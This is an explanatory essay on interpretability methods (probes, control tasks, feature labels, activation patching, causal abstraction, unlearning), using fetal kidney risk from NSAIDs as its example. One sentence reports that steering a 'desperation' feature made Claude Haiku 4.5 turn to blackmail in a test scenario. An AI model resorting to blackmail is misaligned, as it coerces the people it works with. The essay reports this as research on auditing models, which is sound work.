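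Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. A driver's success is therefore not a reliable guide to the map's accuracy. But a map that misplaces the side streets is still wrong about them, and Harding's criterion requires only that such errors be possible. The example is better taken as a warning against inferring from good medical advice that the model represents the kidney accurately.

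### What a probe measures

The usual test of the information criterion is a *probe*, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To look for fetal kidney impairment, the researcher could write 2,000 short case notes, half of which describe an affected fetus. The model processes each note, and the researcher saves the activations h from one layer at the end of the note. The probe then learns to predict the label from those activations, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe has the form

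p = softmax(W h + b).

With two labels, this amounts to taking a weighted sum of the activations and using the softmax to convert that sum into a probability. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The researcher then measures the loss on new notes.

Harding connects this loss to information in the technical sense. If Z is the condition of the kidneys, the information that the activations carry about it is

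I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting it from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information. When half of the notes describe an affected fetus, H(Z) is one bit. An average loss of 0.3 bits on new notes would then indicate that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits.

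This result is weak by itself, because the notes also carry the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Such a probe could infer the state of the kidneys from the wording of the note even if the model had not. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which clues that a child can follow should be easy enough for an adult. Similarly, if a linear probe can read a property, the much more complex later layers presumably could too.

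A linear probe's failure doesn't show that a part lacks the information, because the rest of the network may be able to use information that the probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that models arrange in nonlinear shapes, such as the days of the week in a circle and the periodic table in a spiral. It also describes work on two small language models in which facts about frequently mentioned pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed a linear pattern, while facts about rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, did not, even though the models had learned both kinds well. A linear probe might therefore miss what a model knows about rarer topics such as the ductus arteriosus.

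### Control tasks and later standards

To measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe, Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks*. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to identify parts of speech using 45 possible tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary pairings, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

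selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted in size | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted in size | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the unrestricted probe with a hidden layer did nearly as well on the nonsense task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes at the time, didn't reliably help. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes it easier to tell which word is present.

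If its training and test notes mention the same drugs, a probe for fetal kidney damage could score well by memorising which drug names go with damage. A control task would test for this by giving each drug a random label and measuring how well the probe learns those labels.

The method assumes that the model can't help a probe learn random labels, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe was a prompt that made a language model do the tagging, and it scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags. By the usual measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. If the probe alone produced that score, it should be able to learn the random tags from any representations. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish whether the accuracy came from the probe or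 the model.

Recent studies also use controls designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so only position could help predict them. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels outscored the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

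For the case notes, the obvious shortcuts are the drug and the week of pregnancy. To control for these, a researcher could shuffle the labels among notes that mention the same drug in the same week. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using other information, perhaps the fall in amniotic fluid.

Barez and colleagues recommend using control tasks, choosing the simplest adequate probe, and repeating runs with different random seeds and data splits. They also recommend reporting how a result changes across layers, not only its peak. They describe scoring probes by minimum description length, which favors probes that are both accurate and simple, and so measures how easily a property can be extracted. Researchers still need a causal test to find out whether the model uses the information.

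### Checking a label in both directions

Researchers using a probe start with a property and look for it in the activations. With neurons and learned features, they usually start with the part and label it based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

A label such as "human biology" can be wrong because the component fires on other subjects or because it fails to fire on text about human biology. *Precision* is the share of its firings that fit the label, and *recall* is the share of the relevant text on which it fires. Suppose 20,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a sample concern human biology, and a component fires on 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them about human biology. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%.

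| | Human biology | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fires | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Component silent | 11,000 | 979,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The component's precision is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%, but its recall is only 9,000 out of 20,000, or 45%. Someone who read only the passages on which it fires would see biology nine times out of ten and never see the 11,000 biology tokens it missed. The low recall would also be hard to notice from overall accuracy, which is 98.8%, because a component that never fired would still be right on 98% of tokens.

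Precision also depends on how common the subject is. If only 1,000 of the million tokens concerned human biology, the same component would fire correctly on about 450 tokens and wrongly on about 1,020, so its precision would fall to 31%. A label that seems accurate on medical text may therefore be misleading when the component is used to monitor everyday conversations.

When researchers build the data themselves, they can calculate both figures exactly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) creates artificial activations from 16,384 known features and scores how well each feature learned by a sparse autoencoder works as a classifier for the known feature it matches best. In a real language model, researchers have to decide which tokens count as biology and how strong an activation counts as firing. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

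Searching through many components also produces false matches. If an analyst compares 100,000 features with the label "human biology" and accepts any match that would occur by chance one time in a thousand, about 100 unrelated features will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the usual ways of validating features controls the share of such false discoveries. At the least, an analyst should choose the features on one set of texts and measure precision and recall on another.

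Labels often combine several statements, each of which can be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and checked the type of amino acid named in each description separately from the structural or functional setting. The setting was wrong in five cases, although two of those findings rested on only four and seven examples. An automatic judge of whether features were interpretable responded largely to the amino acid. Of 111 features that were imprecise about amino acids, it rated only one as interpretable. The parts of a label like "kidney damage in pregnancy" also need to be checked separately, since a component that responds to pregnancy alone could be given that label.

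### How often features miss what they should catch

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to recall for thousands of features. For each feature, they took 15 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* was the share of the new passages that activated it. They left the feature's label out of the request. In early trials, including it had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

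The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for a middle layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were kept because they were common enough and still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. Most had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

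The new passages might have failed because they were poor imitations, so annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that had activated the feature. The samples are small, but the results make poor imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

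Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared in seven types of sparse autoencoder. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one, so a feature for human biology could fail to activate when a text discusses kidneys.

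The 82 features make up 6% of the well-labelled ones, so most labels passed this test. However, the filters had removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, including the rare ones that specialised medical knowledge may depend on. The test is also narrower than recall for a subject, because Tian and colleagues compared each feature with passages like its own examples. A feature that always fires on kidney stones would score perfectly even if its label were "human biology" and it missed the heart, the lungs and everything else.

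Combining subjects can lower recall further. In artificial tests with ten known concepts, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared how a sparse autoencoder responded to a pair of concepts and to each concept alone. Precision stayed close to 1 because the pair rarely activated unexpected features. Recall fell because some features that fired for one concept alone did not fire for the pair. It fell less with 50 or 100 concepts, especially in larger dictionaries. The ibuprofen question combines a drug, a stage of pregnancy and the safety of the fetus, so a label tested only on simpler texts may be less reliable there.

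### Human biology is a field

The count of 20,000 human biology tokens in the table above depends on how human biology is defined. A dog's kidneys work much like a person's, a hospital bill is medical without being biological, and "my back is killing me" mentions a body without discussing how it works. Changing the definition changes the results even if the component's behaviour stays the same. A strict definition might count only 12,000 tokens, with the component firing on 7,000 of them, for a precision of 70% and a recall of 58%. A broad definition that included medicine and animal biology might count 40,000 tokens, with the component firing on 9,800 of them, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 25%.

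Any of these definitions is acceptable if the analyst states it in advance. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim about a linear representation should specify the model, the place in the model, the property and the texts. They give the example of two studies of "gender" that may not have studied the same property, since one examined pairs like "king" and "queen" and the other used sentences about nurses. For human biology, a useful specification would list the topics that count, how much of the sample each makes up, and near misses such as veterinary text and recipes. Recall for each topic would then show whether the component covered the field or only a popular part of it.

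A model may also use different categories from the ones researchers test for. The best evidence comes from a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes that tried to tell white pieces from black ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When they changed the categories to "my piece" and "your piece", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network did carry the information, in categories that suited its task of predicting the next move.

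A language model might separate advice from description, or things to warn about from things to explain, more cleanly than it separates human from animal biology. A probe for "human biology" alone wouldn't show this, because a mediocre score could mean either that the information is missing or that the researchers' categories don't match the model's. Researchers can divide the same texts in several ways and compare how easily a simple probe learns each division. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says that it is still unclear how a model's representations relate to human concepts, and so also unclear what criteria should decide whether a feature captures a concept.

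A model's representation of even a single concept changes with context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied 23 models and compared the activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence with those in sentences that brought out, for instance, sensory qualities, typical situations or general knowledge. The words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. Concrete words tended to vary less in direction than abstract ones, which suggests that "kidney" may be easier to follow across texts than "health". The relations between words were more stable than their positions and were similar across models. A set of relations among organs, functions and diseases may therefore be a better candidate for a representation of biology than any one direction.

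### Recognising a subject and knowing about it

All the token counts above measure whether a component recognises the subject of human biology, but claim A seems to be about knowledge. A component could recognise the subject without knowledge of it, just as a librarian can shelve medical books correctly without knowing what the kidneys do.

The theory in *Concept Component Analysis* helps to show the difference. It treats concepts as hidden variables behind a text, such as its tense, sentiment or topic. Under certain assumptions, including that the text leaves almost no doubt about these variables, a model's final activations are approximately

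h ≈ A · (log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …) + b,

where x is the text so far and each entry is the logarithm of the probability that some concept has a particular value. For a topic, the corresponding entry expresses how likely it is that the text is about human biology. Recovering that number perfectly would still leave open what the model knows about human biology.

To test for knowledge, researchers have to keep the topic fixed and vary the facts. "The fetal kidneys produce most of the amniotic fluid in late pregnancy" and "The fetal liver produces most of the amniotic fluid in late pregnancy" have the same topic, but only the first is true. If a probe trained to distinguish true from false sentences in such pairs for some organs also succeeded with other organs, it would be detecting more than the topic.

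The probe might still not be detecting truth. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a Llama model's activations for true and false statements. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably found something that only correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that the activations still carry information about truth, though indirectly. That is enough to meet the information criterion for the original statements, but someone who wants to know whether the model has its facts right needs the result to hold for negated statements too.

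Another approach is to test for information that the prompt doesn't contain. The word "naproxen", for example, contains no information about kidneys. If a probe that wasn't trained on naproxen could read from the model's activations that the drug can harm the fetal kidneys, the information would probably have come from what the model had learned. But the probe might only have detected that naproxen is an NSAID, so the test should include ACE inhibitors, a different class of drugs that can also damage the fetal kidneys. A probe that only detected whether a drug is dangerous in pregnancy would still pass, so the test also needs drugs like the tetracycline antibiotics, which can discolour the child's teeth but which a probe for kidney damage should not flag.

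## Testing whether the model uses that information

Suppose a probe for fetal kidney damage works on drugs that weren't in its training data, doesn't flag the tetracyclines, and scores higher than it does on any control task. The activations then contain the information, but the model may still not use it. Training a probe searches the activations for anything that tracks kidney damage, while the model's later layers respond only to what their own weights pick up.

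An MLP's neurons can hold information that doesn't affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 numbers. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on what the MLP writes. If two neurons have the same output weights, raising one's activation by 0.3 and lowering the other's by 0.3 changes nothing downstream, though a probe on the neurons could still read the difference between them.

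To find out what the model uses, researchers have to *intervene*, which means changing an activation while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To measure the model's answer, let z be the output score for "avoid" minus the score for "fine" at the point where the answer begins. Suppose z is 4 when a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant asks about ibuprofen and −2 when she asks about paracetamol. A z of 4 makes "avoid" about 55 times as likely as "fine".

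*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. If ablating a feature for the fetal kidneys lowers z from 4 to 1, the feature made a difference of 3 on this question. Researchers can remove a contribution by setting the component to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on some unrelated text, and the choice affects the result. If a component is usually at 2 and drops to 1 when kidneys come up, setting it to zero makes the drop larger instead of removing it.

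*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on the paracetamol question and stores the component's activation. The researcher then runs the ibuprofen question with the stored activation in place of the normal one, and reads off z. Replacing the whole question would move z from 4 to −2. If the patch moves it to 1, the patch accounts for

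(1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.5,

or half of the difference between the two questions. Both questions mention 32 weeks, so patching a component that represents only the pregnancy would do nothing, even if ablating it would change the answer. A patch therefore tests only for information that differs between the two prompts.

Researchers can also patch a single direction v, scaled to length one, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

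h_new = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v.

*Steering* adds a chosen amount α of a direction v, so that h_new = h + αv, and measures z at different values of α. This shows how the direction can affect the answer, which may differ from how it affected the answer in the normal run. For example, a "danger" direction that was at zero in the normal run could still raise z to 10 when added.

These methods can test whether a component is *necessary* or *sufficient* for an answer. It is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if copying its state into a run that would have gone the other way produces the answer. Both results depend on the prompts and on what the rest of the network is doing. Suppose two attention heads each deliver a warning about NSAIDs, and either warning is enough. Ablating one head doesn't change the answer, so neither is necessary, and a search by ablation could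 miss both. Copying either head's state into the paracetamol run would produce the warning, so each is sufficient. Any decision with several sufficient reasons raises the same difficulty. The "and" neuron from the earlier example needs both "NSAID" and "late pregnancy", so each input is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

### Two features for green

It is hard to predict from a component's label what intervening on it will do. In preliminary work from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the color of grass. Two learned features in similar middle layers became active on the same word. Both responded to similar texts about green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

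The two features differed because they connected to different later features. The one that had seemed inactive fed into features for the numerical color codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the model does use the feature, but to answer a different question.

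The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
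| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The descriptions that researchers normally use were barely better than guessing. The test used only ten groups, chosen to be confusing, so it doesn't show that such descriptions are useless in general. But auditors often have to choose between features this similar. Several features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5 also looked alike, but only one made the model turn to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers steered with it.

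### Testing an account of the whole computation

*Causal abstraction* extends patching from single components to a proposed account of how the steps fit together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the requirement as

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)).

L is the network and H is the account, a small causal model with named variables. The function τ translates the network's states into values of those variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the account. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same values as translating the intervention with ω and running the account with it.

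Suppose a component is active on the ibuprofen question. It might represent "risk to the fetus from this drug" or "any medicine in pregnancy". To compare these two explanations, a researcher copies the component's state from other questions into the ibuprofen question, where the model normally answers "avoid".

| Question that supplies the state | Prediction if it carries risk to the fetus | Prediction if it carries any medicine in pregnancy |
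|---|---|---|
| Naproxen at 32 weeks | avoid | avoid |
| Paracetamol at 32 weeks | fine | avoid |
| Ibuprofen, not pregnant | fine | fine |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Swapping a component that has no effect would leave every answer at "avoid", which would still match two of the second account's three predictions. Only swaps that should change the answer can show that the model uses the component, and only the paracetamol swap distinguishes between the two accounts.

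Geiger and other researchers had earlier tested a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Two identical objects followed by two other identical objects should give a yes, as should two mismatched pairs. Under the proposed account, the network first checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results. The researchers could not match those steps to groups of neurons, but they could match them to new coordinates made by rotating a layer's original ones. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains the rotation until swapping values along the new coordinates has the effects that the account predicts.

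A simple account seldom fits a real network perfectly, and a researcher can always improve the fit by adding the exceptions to the account. But Geiger and colleagues note that if the account includes every exception, nothing can count as a misrepresentation. A researcher who counts it as an error when a component doesn't respond to some drug is choosing the simpler account, although it fits less well.

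### Where a fact is and where an edit works

It seems natural to expect that the best place to change a fact is the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts with *causal tracing*, which adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, restores one clean internal state, and measures how far the correct answer recovers:

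effect = p(correct | noise, restored state) − p(correct | noise).

For example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A state that brings the probability back up presumably carries the fact. Earlier researchers used average tracing results to choose which layers to edit, and their editing method, ROME, worked well.

For each of 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared the strength of the tracing effect with the success of the edit. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. With other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

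Edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in edit success for tracing to explain. Because edits worked at nearly every layer, a successful edit at one layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries a fact during a run, as tracing does, is a different question from finding where an edit can override that fact. Makelov and colleagues later proposed a mechanism, showing that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights and that such a patch can work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

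### Patching through a dormant pathway

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x. The first number doesn't affect the output because it is multiplied by 0. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

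Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third number. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By the usual standard, the patch has worked perfectly. But it used variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is normally 0.

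Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, so the right next word is "Mary". The researchers copied activations from a version with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model answer "John". They measured how much the patch reduced the difference between the two names' scores. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

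| What the patch replaced | Drop in score difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons of one MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

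Replacing the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, but replacing one direction inside it substantially hindered the model. Removing the part of that direction that no later component can read eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed further tests, so the researchers do not reject patching along directions in general.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" because they see the effects it refers to as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that if a search flips only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, it has found nothing. A drop in score difference can look large without changing any behavior. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score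 difference drops by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without flipping the answer alone.

Another objection is that the test for illusions rejects sound directions. In the toy network, patching along the third number alone gives the correct output of 5, but Wu and colleagues get only 1.8 after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output. This figure depends on scaling, because the shortened direction has a length of 0.45 and stretching it back to length one gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when stretched the same way, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the toy network's separation into real and dormant paths is artificial, because rotating the coordinates exchanges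 their roles. The evidence from GPT-2 matters more, and the two sides largely agree on those measurements. Both found a strong direction in the residual stream and almost no flipped answers from the MLP.

### Parts with a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, patching part of the MLP had a larger effect than patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. If one direction moves the answer by +6 and the whole activation moves it by +4, the remaining directions must contribute about −2. The direction has a larger effect because it leaves out whatever moves the answer the other way, not because it is a purer version of the concept.

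Training tends to find such directions when it rewards a larger effect without limit. On movie reviews, a direction learned this way moved the answer of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They also found places in the network where a learned direction had an effect but patching the whole state had no significant effect.

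Copying the whole state involves no training, so it is a good reference for judging a learned direction. If a learned "fetal kidney" direction moves z by −9 but copying the whole state at the same place moves it by −5, only the −5 describes what the network itself transmits from there. The same check applies to the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream, whose effect, at 140.7%, also exceeded that of the whole state.

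### Compensation and unnatural states

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it was. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes running on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect.

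They identify two causes. The first is the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose one head contributes 3 and another contributes 4 at right angles to it, so the total has length 5. After rescaling, the second head's share is 4/5 = 0.8. If the first head is removed, that share rises to 4/4 = 1, even though the second head's output hasn't changed. The second cause is a small number of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer and suppress it less once an ablation has weakened it. Such opposition may be widespread. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a finding by Oskin that across 18 models, the total push against the predicted word was typically seven times the push for it.

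If ablating a kidney feature leaves the ibuprofen answer unchanged, the model may still have used the feature before the ablation, and other components may have compensated for its loss. Researchers can look for this by removing the suspected main components and then checking which others have become more important. Redundancy can also exist before anything is removed. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models with many independent groups of components that do the same job.

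Large interventions cause a different problem, because they can put the network into states that no text would produce. For example, the "and" neuron normally passes its threshold of 1.2 only when "late pregnancy" and "NSAID" are both fairly high. If a researcher steers "late pregnancy" up by 3, to 3.9, the neuron has an activation of 2.7 even when "NSAID" is zero, which makes a kidney warning more likely in an answer about paracetamol. The experiment seems to show that pregnancy alone triggers the warning, but that doesn't happen in any state the model normally enters.

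Ablations can also push a component outside its natural range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each deletion as one dose on a scale. It compares the doses that come from setting a component to zero or to its average with the component's range on real inputs. Patching uses values from real runs, but it can combine them in ways that no real run would. In the GPT-2 experiment, the patch along the MLP direction produced an output unlike any the MLP gave on normal sentences. Small doses, several kinds of ablation and donor prompts close to the original reduce this risk.

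### Many explanations for one small network

More than one account of a network may pass every intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and output true if either holds.

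The network was small enough for the researchers to try every part of it. They found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly without the rest. For each one, they could assign logical operations to the neurons in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them inside the network. They found both, in a total of 159 places, and every one passed the interchange test with a perfect score.

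Larger networks made this worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which do many tasks with the same weights, but nobody has shown that the effect carries over to them.

The count includes cases in which different neurons implement the same algorithm. These cases matter little to someone who only wants to know how the network reaches its answer, but they matter more for claim A, which names particular components. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic response that we may not need to choose between two explanations if both predict and control the behavior that matters. That works until someone relies on a prediction on which the explanations differ. For example, two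 accounts of the ibuprofen answer could agree on every question in a test set but disagree about a drug that reached the market last month.

### A mapping that can match anything

Causal abstraction uses a mapping to compare a network with an account of how it works. So far the mapping has been a choice of neurons or a rotation, but the general definition allows any reversible mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that does the task.

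Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is that no two inputs produce exactly the same hidden state, so every state identifies its input, however scrambled it looks. An unrestricted mapping can then act as a lookup table. Given the state for "ibuprofen at 32 weeks", it can put the value that the account gives to "risk to the fetus" in a separate slot. The second assumption is that every possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it. After the researcher swaps the contents of the slot, the mapping can therefore turn the result back into a state that produces whatever answer the account requires. The account then passes the swap test perfectly, even though the biology came from the mapping. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the account's variables, and that it already gives the right answers.

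The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on the Pythia language models, using the sentences about Mary and John, and reached 100% interchange accuracy even when the models were randomly initialised and had learned nothing. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached more than 80% with a random network.

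Researchers usually respond by restricting the mapping. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network carries out an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted mappings, and most researchers permit only linear ones, such as rotations. A rotation re-expresses the same activations as new weighted sums, so it is much less able to do the task itself. In Sutter and colleagues' tests on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, while the most flexible mappings scored almost perfectly from the start. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

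Restricting the mapping makes the test informative again, but requires an assumption about how the model stores information. A linear search, like a linear probe, can miss whatever the model stores in a curved arrangement, and its results won't show that it missed anything. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way. The lack of examples is weak evidence that large language models don't, since nearly all the searches looked for linear arrangements.

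Testing the mapping on new cases depends less on this assumption. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, as a lookup table's would be, since the table would have no entry for a new name. For the ibuprofen answer, a researcher could learn the mapping for "risk to the fetus" from questions about ibuprofen and naproxen, then test it by swapping states between questions about diclofenac and questions about drugs that are safe in late pregnancy. Repeating the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the score the mapping could achieve even if the model had no knowledge.

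## Attempts to find, remove and confine biological knowledge

If certain parts of a model hold its knowledge of human biology, disabling them should remove that knowledge and leave nearly everything else intact. This is a severe test of claim A, because those parts must hold all of that knowledge and be used for little else. Researchers call removing knowledge from a trained model *unlearning*, and have mostly tried it on hazardous biology, which developers would like to remove before releasing a model.

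Researchers usually measure a model's hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right. To measure side effects, researchers typically use questions on unrelated subjects from MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

### Suppressing biology features

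Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove biological knowledge from two small Gemma models using features learned by sparse autoencoders. They discarded features that fired too often on Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of tokens, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on papers related to bioweapons and treated the top 10 to 50 as the biology features. This procedure selects features that distinguish the papers from Wikipedia, whatever they represent, so it could select a feature for the style of laboratory reports as easily as one for viruses.

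A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For the older model, that left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

One of its features fired on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. When the researchers set it to zero during a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. They then set the feature to negative values wherever it fired. A value of −5 changed little, but by about −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with more than 99% probability. The model's scores on unrelated subjects did not fall until the value went below −30.

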